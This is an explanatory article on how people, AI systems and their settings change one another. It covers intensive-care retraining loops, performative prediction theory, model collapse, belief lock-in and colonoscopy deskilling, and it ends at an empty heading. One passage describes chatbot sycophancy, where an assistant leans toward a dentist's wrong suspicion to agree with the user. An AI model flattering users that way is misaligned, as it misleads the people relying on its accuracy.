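# Safety and reliability when people, AI systems and their environments change together

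## What does it mean for people, AI systems and their environments to change together?

Human-AI coevolution is a process in which people and AI systems keep changing each other's behaviour. People adapt to the systems they use, developers update the systems using records of what people did, and the environment around both (patients, roads, markets, laws) also keeps changing for other reasons. This creates a problem for safety because evaluators usually judge a system safe at one moment, with one group of users in one setting, and people then use it for years.

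### A case from intensive care

An intensive-care unit might use a diagnostic program that reads a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the first 48 hours and flags the patients likely to die. At first the doctors check every flag against their own judgement. After some months of mostly correct flags, they check less. Then the program wrongly flags a patient who would have lived. The doctors trust the flag and switch from curative treatment to palliative care (pain relief and comfort), and the patient dies. The hospital's records now show a correct prediction. Engineers retrain the program on those records, and the new version flags more patients like that one. Meanwhile, the patients also change as the local population ages or a new virus arrives.

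That story is hypothetical, but *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the retraining part of it on 31,269 real intensive-care records from one hospital. About one in ten of the patients had died. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor accepted the prediction, the researchers changed that patient's record from survival to death before the next update. When doctors accepted every prediction, the false positive rate (the share of survivors wrongly marked as likely to die) kept rising over successive updates. It rose more slowly when doctors accepted only some predictions. In the runs with a simple linear model, a standard accuracy score barely changed, because it measures only how well a model ranks dying patients above survivors. That ranking stayed roughly the same even as the model began to flag healthier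 patients as likely to die.

In the simulation without the feedback loop, a model updated every year beat one trained on data up to 1997 and then left alone. With the loop and doctors who fully trusted the model, the frozen model did better. A hospital can therefore do worse whether or not it updates its model. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. Every false alarm that a simulated doctor accepts ends in a death, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen on a real ward. The mechanism is more worrying than the numbers, because a model can get worse even when it fits the data it receives and engineers keep it current.

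Three things change in this case: the doctors, the program, and the patients with the hospital around them. The program influences the doctors through its flags, and the doctors influence the patients through treatment. The patients' outcomes then return to the program as training data. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the inputs it later receives. Doctors also learn how far to trust the program from what happens to patients, and patients can react to the program directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that alter what they predict, gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because they know that a "high-risk" label brings extra follow-up care.

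### Reliability and safety

Engineers distinguish safety from reliability, though everyday speech treats the two words as near synonyms. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, takes its definitions of both from an international standard. A reliable item does what its specification requires, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

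A system can be reliable without being safe. A column on software and safety in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the example of firing a gun in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, and then firing it in a crowded mall. The gun works equally well both times, but only the desert shot is safe. The column also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

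A system can also be unreliable without being unsafe. If a flagging program crashes every other morning, the ward stays safe as long as the doctors can manage without it. If they lose that ability by relying on the program, which is called deskilling, the same crash becomes dangerous. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson states the general rule that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

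Both of the standard's definitions depend on stated conditions, which coevolution can change. Engineers call the conditions under which they intend a system to be safe its operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road types, speeds and weather. For the intensive-care program, the domain must also include assumptions about people, such as that doctors form their own view of a patient before they look at the flag. Unlike the weather, doctors respond to the system, so ordinary use can take the system outside its domain.

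### Drift from outside and drift from within

The kind of drift that matters for safety is a gradual change in behaviour or data that moves a system away from the conditions under which someone judged it safe. Fybish and Susnjak use the word more broadly, for any change over time in the process that generates the data, but their distinction between exogenous and performative drift applies here too. Exogenous drift has a cause outside the AI system, such as an ageing population in their hospital example. Performative drift comes from the system's own outputs and people's responses to them, as when a prediction that a patient will die leads doctors to withdraw treatment.

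The COVID-19 pandemic is a well-documented, though sudden, example of change from outside. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used program that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients for whom the program raised alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The number of daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after its nurses complained that there were too many.

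Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and some of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of staff. The nurses' complaints and the shutdown were responses to the program's output, so a virus started the change and people continued it, which is probably the usual pattern. Telling the two kinds of drift apart in a hospital's data takes special methods.

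Outside changes can also alter the definition of what a program predicts. In 2016 international guidelines redefined sepsis, moving from general signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so a patient's diagnosis could change even if their condition did not. Programs built on the old definition have since performed erratically against the new one, according to the review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

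### From one conversation to a generation of models

These loops run at very different speeds, and the fastest fits inside one conversation. For example, a dentist might tell a chatbot about a suspected diagnosis that is wrong, then ask about an X-ray. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so the answer may lean towards the dentist's suspicion and seem to confirm it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes this loop as a possibility that follows from its results, but the study did not test the whole loop. Such loops need not escalate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. It adds that, in research on media use, other experiences can weaken such loops as well as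 strengthen them.

People's habits and trust change over months of using a chatbot. They learn which phrasings get useful answers and how to work around its limits, while the chatbot adapts to their changed behavior. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) concludes that, after a while, each is responding to a partner that has changed. Tests with first-time users therefore provide little information about how the two interact later.

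In the retraining cycle, which comes next, developers retrain the system on records of its use. In the intensive-care simulation this happened once a year. On commercial platforms the interval can be much shorter, and outsiders often do not know how long it is.

The slowest loop spans generations of models and of professionals. *Large Language Models and User Trust* (2024) describes how this could happen in medicine. Clinicians would trust language models more and practise their own skills less, while developers would train later models on a growing share of text written by earlier ones. The clinicians and the models would then get worse together. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure this combined decline.

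*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), sorts the hospital loops in a similar way. Trust changes in the short term, as doctors see how the program's advice turns out. In the medium term, the organisation adjusts alert thresholds and retrains. Deskilling happens over the long term, and Karraz and Shahin consider it practically irreversible within the life of a single installation. They built the scheme from a review of 52 publications and present its links as propositions for others to test.

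These speeds of change make it hard to gather evidence. A randomised trial typically takes a year or more, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that the model may be out of date when the trial ends. The doctors may also have changed by then. A careful trial can therefore produce sound results about a combination of model and doctors that no longer exists.

### What researchers have followed so far

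The broadest statement of the subject comes from a group of computer scientists, physicists and social scientists. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, define it as a process in which people and algorithms "continuously influence each other". They concede that technology and society have always shaped one another, through the printing press or television, and that librarians recommended books long before software did. What AI has done, in their view, is magnify five aspects of the process:

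- Pervasiveness: recommendation algorithms sit in every kind of online platform, from shops to maps.
- Persuasiveness: data on individual choices lets platforms fit suggestions closely to each person.
- Traceability: platforms keep a lasting record of both the suggestion and the choice that followed.
- Speed: companies can retrain with little or no human oversight.
- Complexity: huge numbers of users meet huge numbers of items.

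They support this list with arguments rather than measurements. They also limit the claim to recommendation systems, which they contrast with medical diagnostic tools that help with specific tasks. The intensive-care program leaves a trace in the records and could be retrained quickly, but it is hardly pervasive. One of their examples shows more clearly what the other features add. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Each driver had received a sensible route, but together the routes changed the traffic that the apps measure before recommending the next route.

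Pedreschi and colleagues' main complaint is that evidence is scarce. They found only "a handful of studies" that model the loop itself. One study simulated a policing program that sends officers to the districts with the most predicted crime; the officers discover more crime there, and their reports draw still more officers. Most research examines only how recommendations affect choices. The usual data show what users chose at one moment but not the earlier recommendations that had influenced them, and platforms do not disclose how often they retrain their systems. For every turn of the loop, researchers would need to know what the system suggested, how people reacted, and how the developers then retrained it. Even that might not settle cause and effect. *Social Physics* (2026) notes that companies often apply these systems to whole populations, leaving no untreated group for comparison.

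The literature has since grown. *Human–AI Coevolution*, an online index run by CHATS-Lab at Northeastern University, lists more than 184 papers. But many of them cover only half of the feedback loop, because they examine how people's skill, trust or writing changes and treat the AI system as fixed.

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, has also largely overlooked long-term change, according to *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). Shen, Knearem and colleagues screened 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 and analysed 411. They found that this work mostly treated alignment as a one-way, static task of fitting AI systems to fixed human values. They propose also studying how people adjust their thinking and behaviour to AI.

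Shen and colleagues end with three challenges, ordered from near-term to long-term. The last is called "Safeguarding Coadaptation", but most of it concerns ways for people to notice and stop unwanted actions by more autonomous systems, through override mechanisms, monitoring dashboards and training exercises. They address slow mutual change under the middle challenge, where they call for methods to keep updating AI systems as people and societies change, and for continuous study of how AI affects people. Their search ended in early 2024, so the gap they found applies to research up to that point.

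### When the change is an improvement

Coevolution can leave both sides better off. Pedreschi and colleagues expect that recommendation systems built around shared goals could steer coevolution towards good outcomes. On a smaller scale, *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) describes a personal assistant whose user shares more data when it is useful and withdraws access when it is not, so the assistant improves on terms the user sets. The design is conceptual, and one serious failure may destroy trust that took many successes to build.

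Hospitals use programs that predict which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with them and prevent it. If the follow-up works, the patients stay well and the prediction turns out false. This is called performative drift, and causing it is the purpose of the program. Drift is a sign that a hospital's old safety evidence may no longer apply, but it doesn't show that patients are worse off, and accuracy can fall because they are doing better. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can prescribe preventive medicine. The more infections the doctors prevent, the less accurate the model appears. Engineers may respond by retraining it on the latest records, but *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data may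 remove useful signals. The retrained model may then treat the patients it helped to save as people who were never at risk.

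## Why can the whole drift when every part works as designed?

In the intensive-care example, the program gets worse although nobody makes an obvious mistake. Testing the doctors, the program and the records separately would not explain the decline, because the connections between them cause it.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the size of a small change after one trip around a feedback loop, divided by its original size. In an invented example, one version of the program wrongly flags ten extra patients. The doctors accept half of those flags, so five patients who would have lived die, and their deaths are recorded as correct predictions. If each such record leads the next version to flag 1.2 similar patients, that version wrongly flags six, so the loop gain is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The next two versions wrongly flag 3.6 and then about 2 patients, and the number keeps shrinking toward zero, for a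 total of 25 wrong flags across all versions.

Now suppose that, after a good year, the doctors accept nine flags in ten. The gain becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and each version makes more of these errors than the one before. The program is the same, and the doctors had good reason to trust it more. Whether errors grow depends on the product, so it isn't enough to measure only the program's 1.2 or only the doctors' 0.9.

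A feedback loop with a gain below 1 can settle down and still end up far from the conditions in which evaluators tested it. If something outside the loop keeps pushing with a force of 1, the total effect settles at 1/(1 − gain), which is twice the push at a gain of 0.5 and ten times the push at 0.9.

Some feedback loops counteract a change. When a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers fill it, so the app then predicts a busy road and sends drivers elsewhere. The change reverses direction each time around the loop, but the same rule determines whether it fades or grows. Real loops also have limits. For example, a program can flag at most all of its patients. Growth must stop at or before the limit, though the outcome there may be terrible.

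### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed mathematics of such loops. It represents a model by its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model an institution uses. The paper replaces that assumption with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that appear once the institution uses model θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on a single data point z.

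Retraining then works as follows. The institution uses model θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and picks as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest average loss on those data. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when θ moves by one unit. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance: how much probability has to shift, multiplied by how far.
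- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or θ moves by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. A steep-sided bowl holds the best model in place more firmly than a shallow dish.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if two models differ by one unit, their successors after retraining differ by at most εβ/γ. That ratio is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. When it is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

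Suppose, for example, that a hospital forecasts the average length of stay, θ, in days. Staff plan discharges around the forecast, so actual stays average 10 + εθ. If the loss is squared error, the best forecast for any batch of data is its average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ. For this loss, γ and β both equal 2, so the limit is ε = 1.

| Retrainings | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.1 |
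|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 46.4 |

With ε = 0.5, the forecast approaches 20, which is a stable point because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The final forecast is accurate on average, but patients stay twice as long as they would if it had no influence. With ε = 1.1, the forecast grows without limit. A stable point exists mathematically at −100, but each retraining moves the forecast further from it.

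The theorem gives a guarantee below the threshold. Above it, retraining may or may not fail. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if the loss lacks either smoothness or strong convexity, however small ε is. The lack of strong convexity matters in practice. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the two most common losses in machine learning are not strongly convex at every data point unless engineers add a penalty term.

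A sudden jump in people's response can also keep retraining from settling. In one example from the original paper, the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Institutions often create such jumps by acting at a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo point to public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which makes the actual chance of graduating jump at that point.

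In the basic theory, the environment has no memory and reacts to every model as if it were the first, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The same model must always produce the same data, so the theory can't describe doctors whose trust grows over several versions or the arrival of a new virus. Researchers have since built versions of the theory that include memory or some outside change. Perdomo and colleagues also chose the size of ε instead of measuring it, because they tested retraining on real credit records but simulated how loan applicants would alter their details.

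### Why a stable point need not be a good one

Suppose the hospital's software cannot forecast more than 100 days. With ε = 1.1, the forecast climbs to 100 and remains there. Actual stays then average 120 days, but 100 is the closest forecast the software allows, so retraining produces it again. The first forecast, zero, was wrong by only 10 days, while this stable point is wrong by 20, the largest error of any forecast in the range.

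*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the same thing happens with a gain below 1. Every data point equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Set β and γ to 1 and ε to 0.75. Each retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges smoothly to 0. The loss that a model incurs on the data it causes, called its performative risk, is −0.25θ², and lower is better. Starting from θ = 1, the risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, the worst possible value, at the stable point. Each retraining picks the best model for the latest data but makes the result worse, because it does not account for how the new model will change the data. In this example, the same happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

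Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models and the best models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller and colleagues argue that in many settings this distance is so large that the result is uninformative. They also found a second threshold, at half the first. When ε is below γ/2β and the data respond to the model in a suitably regular way, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so an institution can find its lowest point by searching for it, which plain retraining does not do.

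An institution has trouble noticing a bad stable point from its own records. It can check stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether it gets the same model again. But to check that the model is the best one, it would need to know what data every other model would have led to. In a survey of performative prediction, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where what people hear never challenges what they believe.

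The same survey separates two ways to lower performative risk. An institution can learn, by fitting the present data better, or steer, by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. This leaves a serious gap in the theory for safety, because the model with the lowest performative risk is only the best predictor. If doctors withdrew treatment from every patient whom the mortality program flagged, those patients would die as predicted and the program's loss would fall. Anyone who wants to apply these theorems to safety has to include harm to patients in the loss function, which the usual measures of accuracy do not do.

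### Past the threshold

When plain retraining fails to find a stable model, finding one by any other method is also hard in general, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. When εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. It is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, in games of any kind. They consider an efficient method unlikely. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly, as in the length-of-stay example. Although anyone can solve for the stable point by hand when there is only one parameter, the problem becomes hard with many parameters and high precision.

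Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by seeking a weaker form of stability. They study "no-regret" online algorithms, which update a model after each new piece of data. Over a long run, the average loss of these algorithms is nearly as low as that of the best single model picked in hindsight. They proved that if an institution keeps every version of the model and picks one at random for each case, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do much better on average on the data that the mixture causes. The proof assumes that losses are bounded but assumes nothing about how people respond, so it holds even when people react strongly or their responses jump at a cutoff. A related result covers responses that depend on every earlier model, but its guarantee applies to the whole sequence of models.

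In the alternating example, a model retrained on only the latest data swings between 0 and 1 forever, while one retrained on the whole history averages out the swings and settles near one half, which is also the best answer in that case. The guarantee does not ensure the best answer in general, and Farina and Perdomo say that stable solutions can still have the highest performative risk.

In the length-of-stay example, averaging over past data delays the drift but does not prevent it. With ε = 1.1 and a limit of 100 days, a forecast retrained on the latest data reaches the limit after eight rounds. If the hospital instead averages over all the data it has ever collected, the forecast takes about 600 rounds to reach the same limit, and then stays there. A hospital that retrains once a year would take about 600 years to get there, so the limit would not matter in practice, but a platform that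 retrains every hour would get there in less than a month.

### Model collapse

Whether engineers keep old data matters more directly when later models learn from data that earlier models produced. The later models can then lose quality, which is called model collapse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it as a model failing to capture important parts of the original distribution, and they treat it as a special case of retraining in a feedback loop.

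A toy calculation shows how errors build up when new data replace the old instead of being added to them. Suppose a first model estimates an average from 100 real records. It then generates 100 artificial records, a second model estimates the same average from those, and the process repeats. If each new batch replaces the last, every estimate carries over the full error of the one before and adds a new random error. The loop gain is 1, so no error fades. By the hundredth model, the typical error is ten times that of the first.

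If the engineers keep every batch, the hundredth makes up only 1% of the training data, so its new error counts for only a hundredth as much. The typical error then levels off at about 1.3 times the first model's.

Drift affects rare cases more than it affects averages. A condition that affects one patient in a hundred is missing from a random batch of 100 records about 37% of the time. If that batch replaces everything before it, the next model has no examples of the condition to learn from and cannot generate it. If the engineers keep the original records and the condition appears there, every later model can still learn about it.

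Most real systems fall between these two cases because people keep adding data of their own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining a generative model on its own output converges as long as the generated share of the data is small enough. Accumulating data also has a drawback that the toy calculation leaves out, because it assumes that the true average never changes. Records from before a pandemic protect a model from its own errors, but they also keep it fitted to patients unlike those now on the ward.

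### When people and an AI system count the same evidence twice

In the examples so far, the data changed because people acted on a prediction or because a model generated the data. Beliefs can also go wrong about something that predictions don't affect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people who all try to estimate a fixed, unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new, noisy measurement. The AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person combines that broadcast with their own measurements. The people never talk to one another.

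Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what that person reported before, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI system then treats the inflated belief as new evidence and broadcasts it again.

The strength of this loop depends on λ₁, the weight the AI system gives to each person's stated certainty, and λ₂, the weight each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's certainty at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as much evidence. The AI system's certainty reaches each person at a weight of λ₂ and comes back from each of them at a weight of λ₁, so the gain for the round trip is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

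Qiu and colleagues proved that the group finds the truth if this product is at most 1 and locks in a false belief if it is greater. With 100 people and the AI system, N is 101. If the trust weights are 0.09 each way, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and the group finds the truth. Raising both weights to 0.11, a change nobody in the group would notice, brings the product to 1.21, and the group locks in a false belief.

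The false belief comes from the way certainty grows. Real measurements arrive at a steady rate, so real evidence grows in proportion to time. Above the threshold, double-counted evidence grows exponentially. After a while a new measurement has almost no weight against it, and the group keeps whatever error it had early on, with ever more confidence. (The theorem as printed refers to each person's private estimate, which reaches the truth in any case. The proof deals with the combined belief.)

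"False" here means only that the group does not end exactly on the right number. The theorem does not establish how large the remaining error is, and that error may be small if many people took good measurements at the start. The group's certainty is probably more dangerous than the error, because the group can no longer correct itself.

How widely the result applies depends on how trust changes as the group grows. If the weights stay constant, almost any group will cross the threshold once it is large enough. With weights of only 0.01 each way, just over 10,000 people are enough, and popular chatbots have far more users than that. But Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. The table starts from the safe case above, keeps λ₂ at 0.09, and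 shows the gain under three assumptions about λ₁.

| People | λ₁ stays at 0.09 | λ₁ falls with the square root of group size | λ₁ falls in proportion to group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 81 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,100 | 81 | 0.81 |

In the last column, the size of the group cancels out. Lock-in then depends on the total weight the AI system gives the group, multiplied by λ₂. If the system treated the group as a single fully trusted informant, that total would be 1, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. So the claim that lock-in needs only modest trust holds only if the weight per person falls more slowly than the group grows. Either outcome is plausible, because a million people deserve more weight than one if they have independent evidence, but not if they all repeat the same chatbot. Qiu and colleagues looked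 for signs of lock-in in simulated conversations and chat logs, and they call that evidence preliminary, but they did not estimate the weights for any real system.

An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between people and to change slowly. The condition is then that the product of each person's two weights, summed over everyone, stays above 1. A minority of very trusting users could meet this condition if their reports also counted heavily in training. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and sources of AI ability that do not depend on users as opposing influences, but leave open how strongly these would pull a group back towards the truth.

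### How fast the AI system updates

A group can end up with a worse answer even if nothing runs away. Four researchers at MIT, Columbia and Dartmouth, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied a model in which people average beliefs and do not add up evidence, so certainty cannot explode. Each person receives one noisy signal at the start and nothing afterwards. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of their acquaintances' beliefs and the output of an AI aggregator, a system that trains on what the population believes. The aggregator updates by the rule

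new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. A low ρ means fast updating. In the end everyone holds the same belief, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far it lies from the plain average of all the original signals. They call that distance the learning gap.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main result concerns two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members mostly talk within their own group. Even without an AI system, the majority's signals count for too much. The aggregator's developers choose how heavily to weight each group in training, but they do not know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI system. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the aggregator updates more slowly than a certain threshold, a range of training weights narrows the learning gap in every environment they consider,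 but if it updates faster, essentially no choice of weights does so in all of them.

This is a weaker claim than that fast updating makes people less well informed, since a fast aggregator may still help in a setting that the developers understand precisely. The proof also assumes strong segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, contacts within a group must be more than four times as likely as contacts across groups in every environment considered, and more than forty times as likely in the most segregated ones. Acemoglu and colleagues say that these bounds simplify the proof and are not necessary for the result.

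The formula for the final belief shows why slow updating helps. As ρ approaches 1, the final belief approaches the aggregator's first training average, which it computed before people had influenced one another. A slow aggregator works because it preserves the original, independent signals. But in this model no new information arrives, so old information never goes out of date. Information in a hospital does go out of date, and the intensive-care simulation showed the same trade-off between frozen and updated models.

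Giving the minority more weight does not always help either. When both groups rely on the AI system equally, and only moderately, it helps at middling levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is very low or very high. Acemoglu and colleagues get better results from separate local aggregators, each trained only on the group that has first-hand knowledge of a topic. For every topic, these do better than having no aggregator. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that each group relies more on the aggregator for its own topic and that someone has already worked out which group knows what.

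### A claimed tipping point for human thinking

None of these models includes what people lose when they stop practising. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) attempt to add this loss in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. Their model tracks human cognitive capacity (H), the quality of the shared data (Q) and the capability of AI models (M), with people handing over a fraction u of their thinking. They claim that people and models improve together while u is below a critical value, but that this healthy state becomes unstable above it and the system moves to a poor one.

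Their equations do not support the claim. With two constants, p and q, in place of longer products of constants in the paper, they read:

- rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H
- rate of change of Q = cH − puM + r_Q
- rate of change of M = eQ − quM + r_M

The letters a, b, c, e, p and q are positive constants, and the r terms stand for outside help such as education or data curation. For a fixed u above 0, these equations are linear and have exactly one fixed point, a state at which all three rates are zero. To see whether it is stable, one asks how a small disturbance develops. It grows or fades at rates x that solve

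(x + bu)(x² + qux + epu) = 0.

The first bracket gives x = −bu, which is negative. The second gives two solutions that add up to −qu and multiply to epu. Because their sum is negative and their product is positive, both have a negative real part. Every disturbance therefore fades whenever u is above 0. Wu and colleagues call their tipping point a transcritical bifurcation, in which two fixed points meet and exchange stability, but this system has only one fixed point.

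In the equations, the steady level of H falls smoothly as u rises. It equals (a(1 − u) + r_H)/(bu), which, with a = b = 1 and no outside help, gives 4 at u = 0.2, 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8. The steady level of Q changes linearly with H. In their simulation, Wu and colleagues place the critical u where the gradient of Q changes most. A curve of this shape is steepest, and bends most sharply, at the lowest u on the graph, so the "threshold" would depend on where the graph begins, unless the simulation contains limits that the equations leave out. The equations also explain the regime of joint growth. When u is small, the system climbs slowly towards a high fixed point, and it grows without end only if u is exactly 0.

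The feedback is also incomplete. Wu and colleagues describe a loop from human cognition to data to models and back to cognition, but M does not appear in the equation for H. People's capacity falls in this model because someone sets u high, and the quality of the AI has no effect on it. The remaining loop, between data and models, dampens itself because better data improve the models, more capable models produce more synthetic content, and that content lowers the quality of the data.

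Wu and colleagues call their model minimal and conceptual, and the idea behind it may still be right. The model can have a tipping point if u rises as skill H falls, meaning that people hand over more of their thinking as they get worse at it. The fixed point loses stability once a one-unit fall in H raises u by more than bu/(a + bH), which is 0.25 when a = b = 1, u = 0.5 and H = 1. People recover from a lapse in practice if the rise in u is below this limit, but above it, the loss of skill leads to more reliance, which reduces their skill further.

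## How do people's skill and vigilance change as they rely on an AI system?

In a model where people rely more on AI as they lose skill, their skill can spiral downwards. Whether this happens to real people depends on how using AI changes them, which it can do in at least three ways. They may practise less, until they can no longer do the task well alone. They may check the AI's answers less, although they are still able to. Or they may keep trusting a system after it has become less accurate. Each change can lead a person to accept a wrong answer, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has lost a skill needs practice, while a doctor who still trusts a system that has become less accurate needs to know how accurate it is now.

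The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, even though they have to take over in exactly the cases it cannot handle. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), she also worried that later operators would lack the experience of those in her day, who had once done the work by hand. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes the same argument about AI, whose best users today built their judgement before the tools existed.

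### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the program was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

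When the program was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Comparing aided with unaided examinations in the same months would therefore make the program appear to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

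The study has serious weaknesses. It compared results before and after AI was introduced, and midway through, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients before and after may therefore have differed in ways that the records do not show. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou expects that this did not remove all the distortion. She also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so rushed examinations could have contributed to the drop. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which would also happen if those centres had had an unusually good three months at the start.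 The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the program was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a program. If so, the Polish result comes more from doctors checking less than from lost ability, and it might reverse quickly.

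A later trial in Norway fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
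|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% is statistically significant, so the trial found neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among the critics of the Polish study, in a letter that shares its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In reply to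 the critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating, and it seems right to treat it that way.

### Giving up sooner

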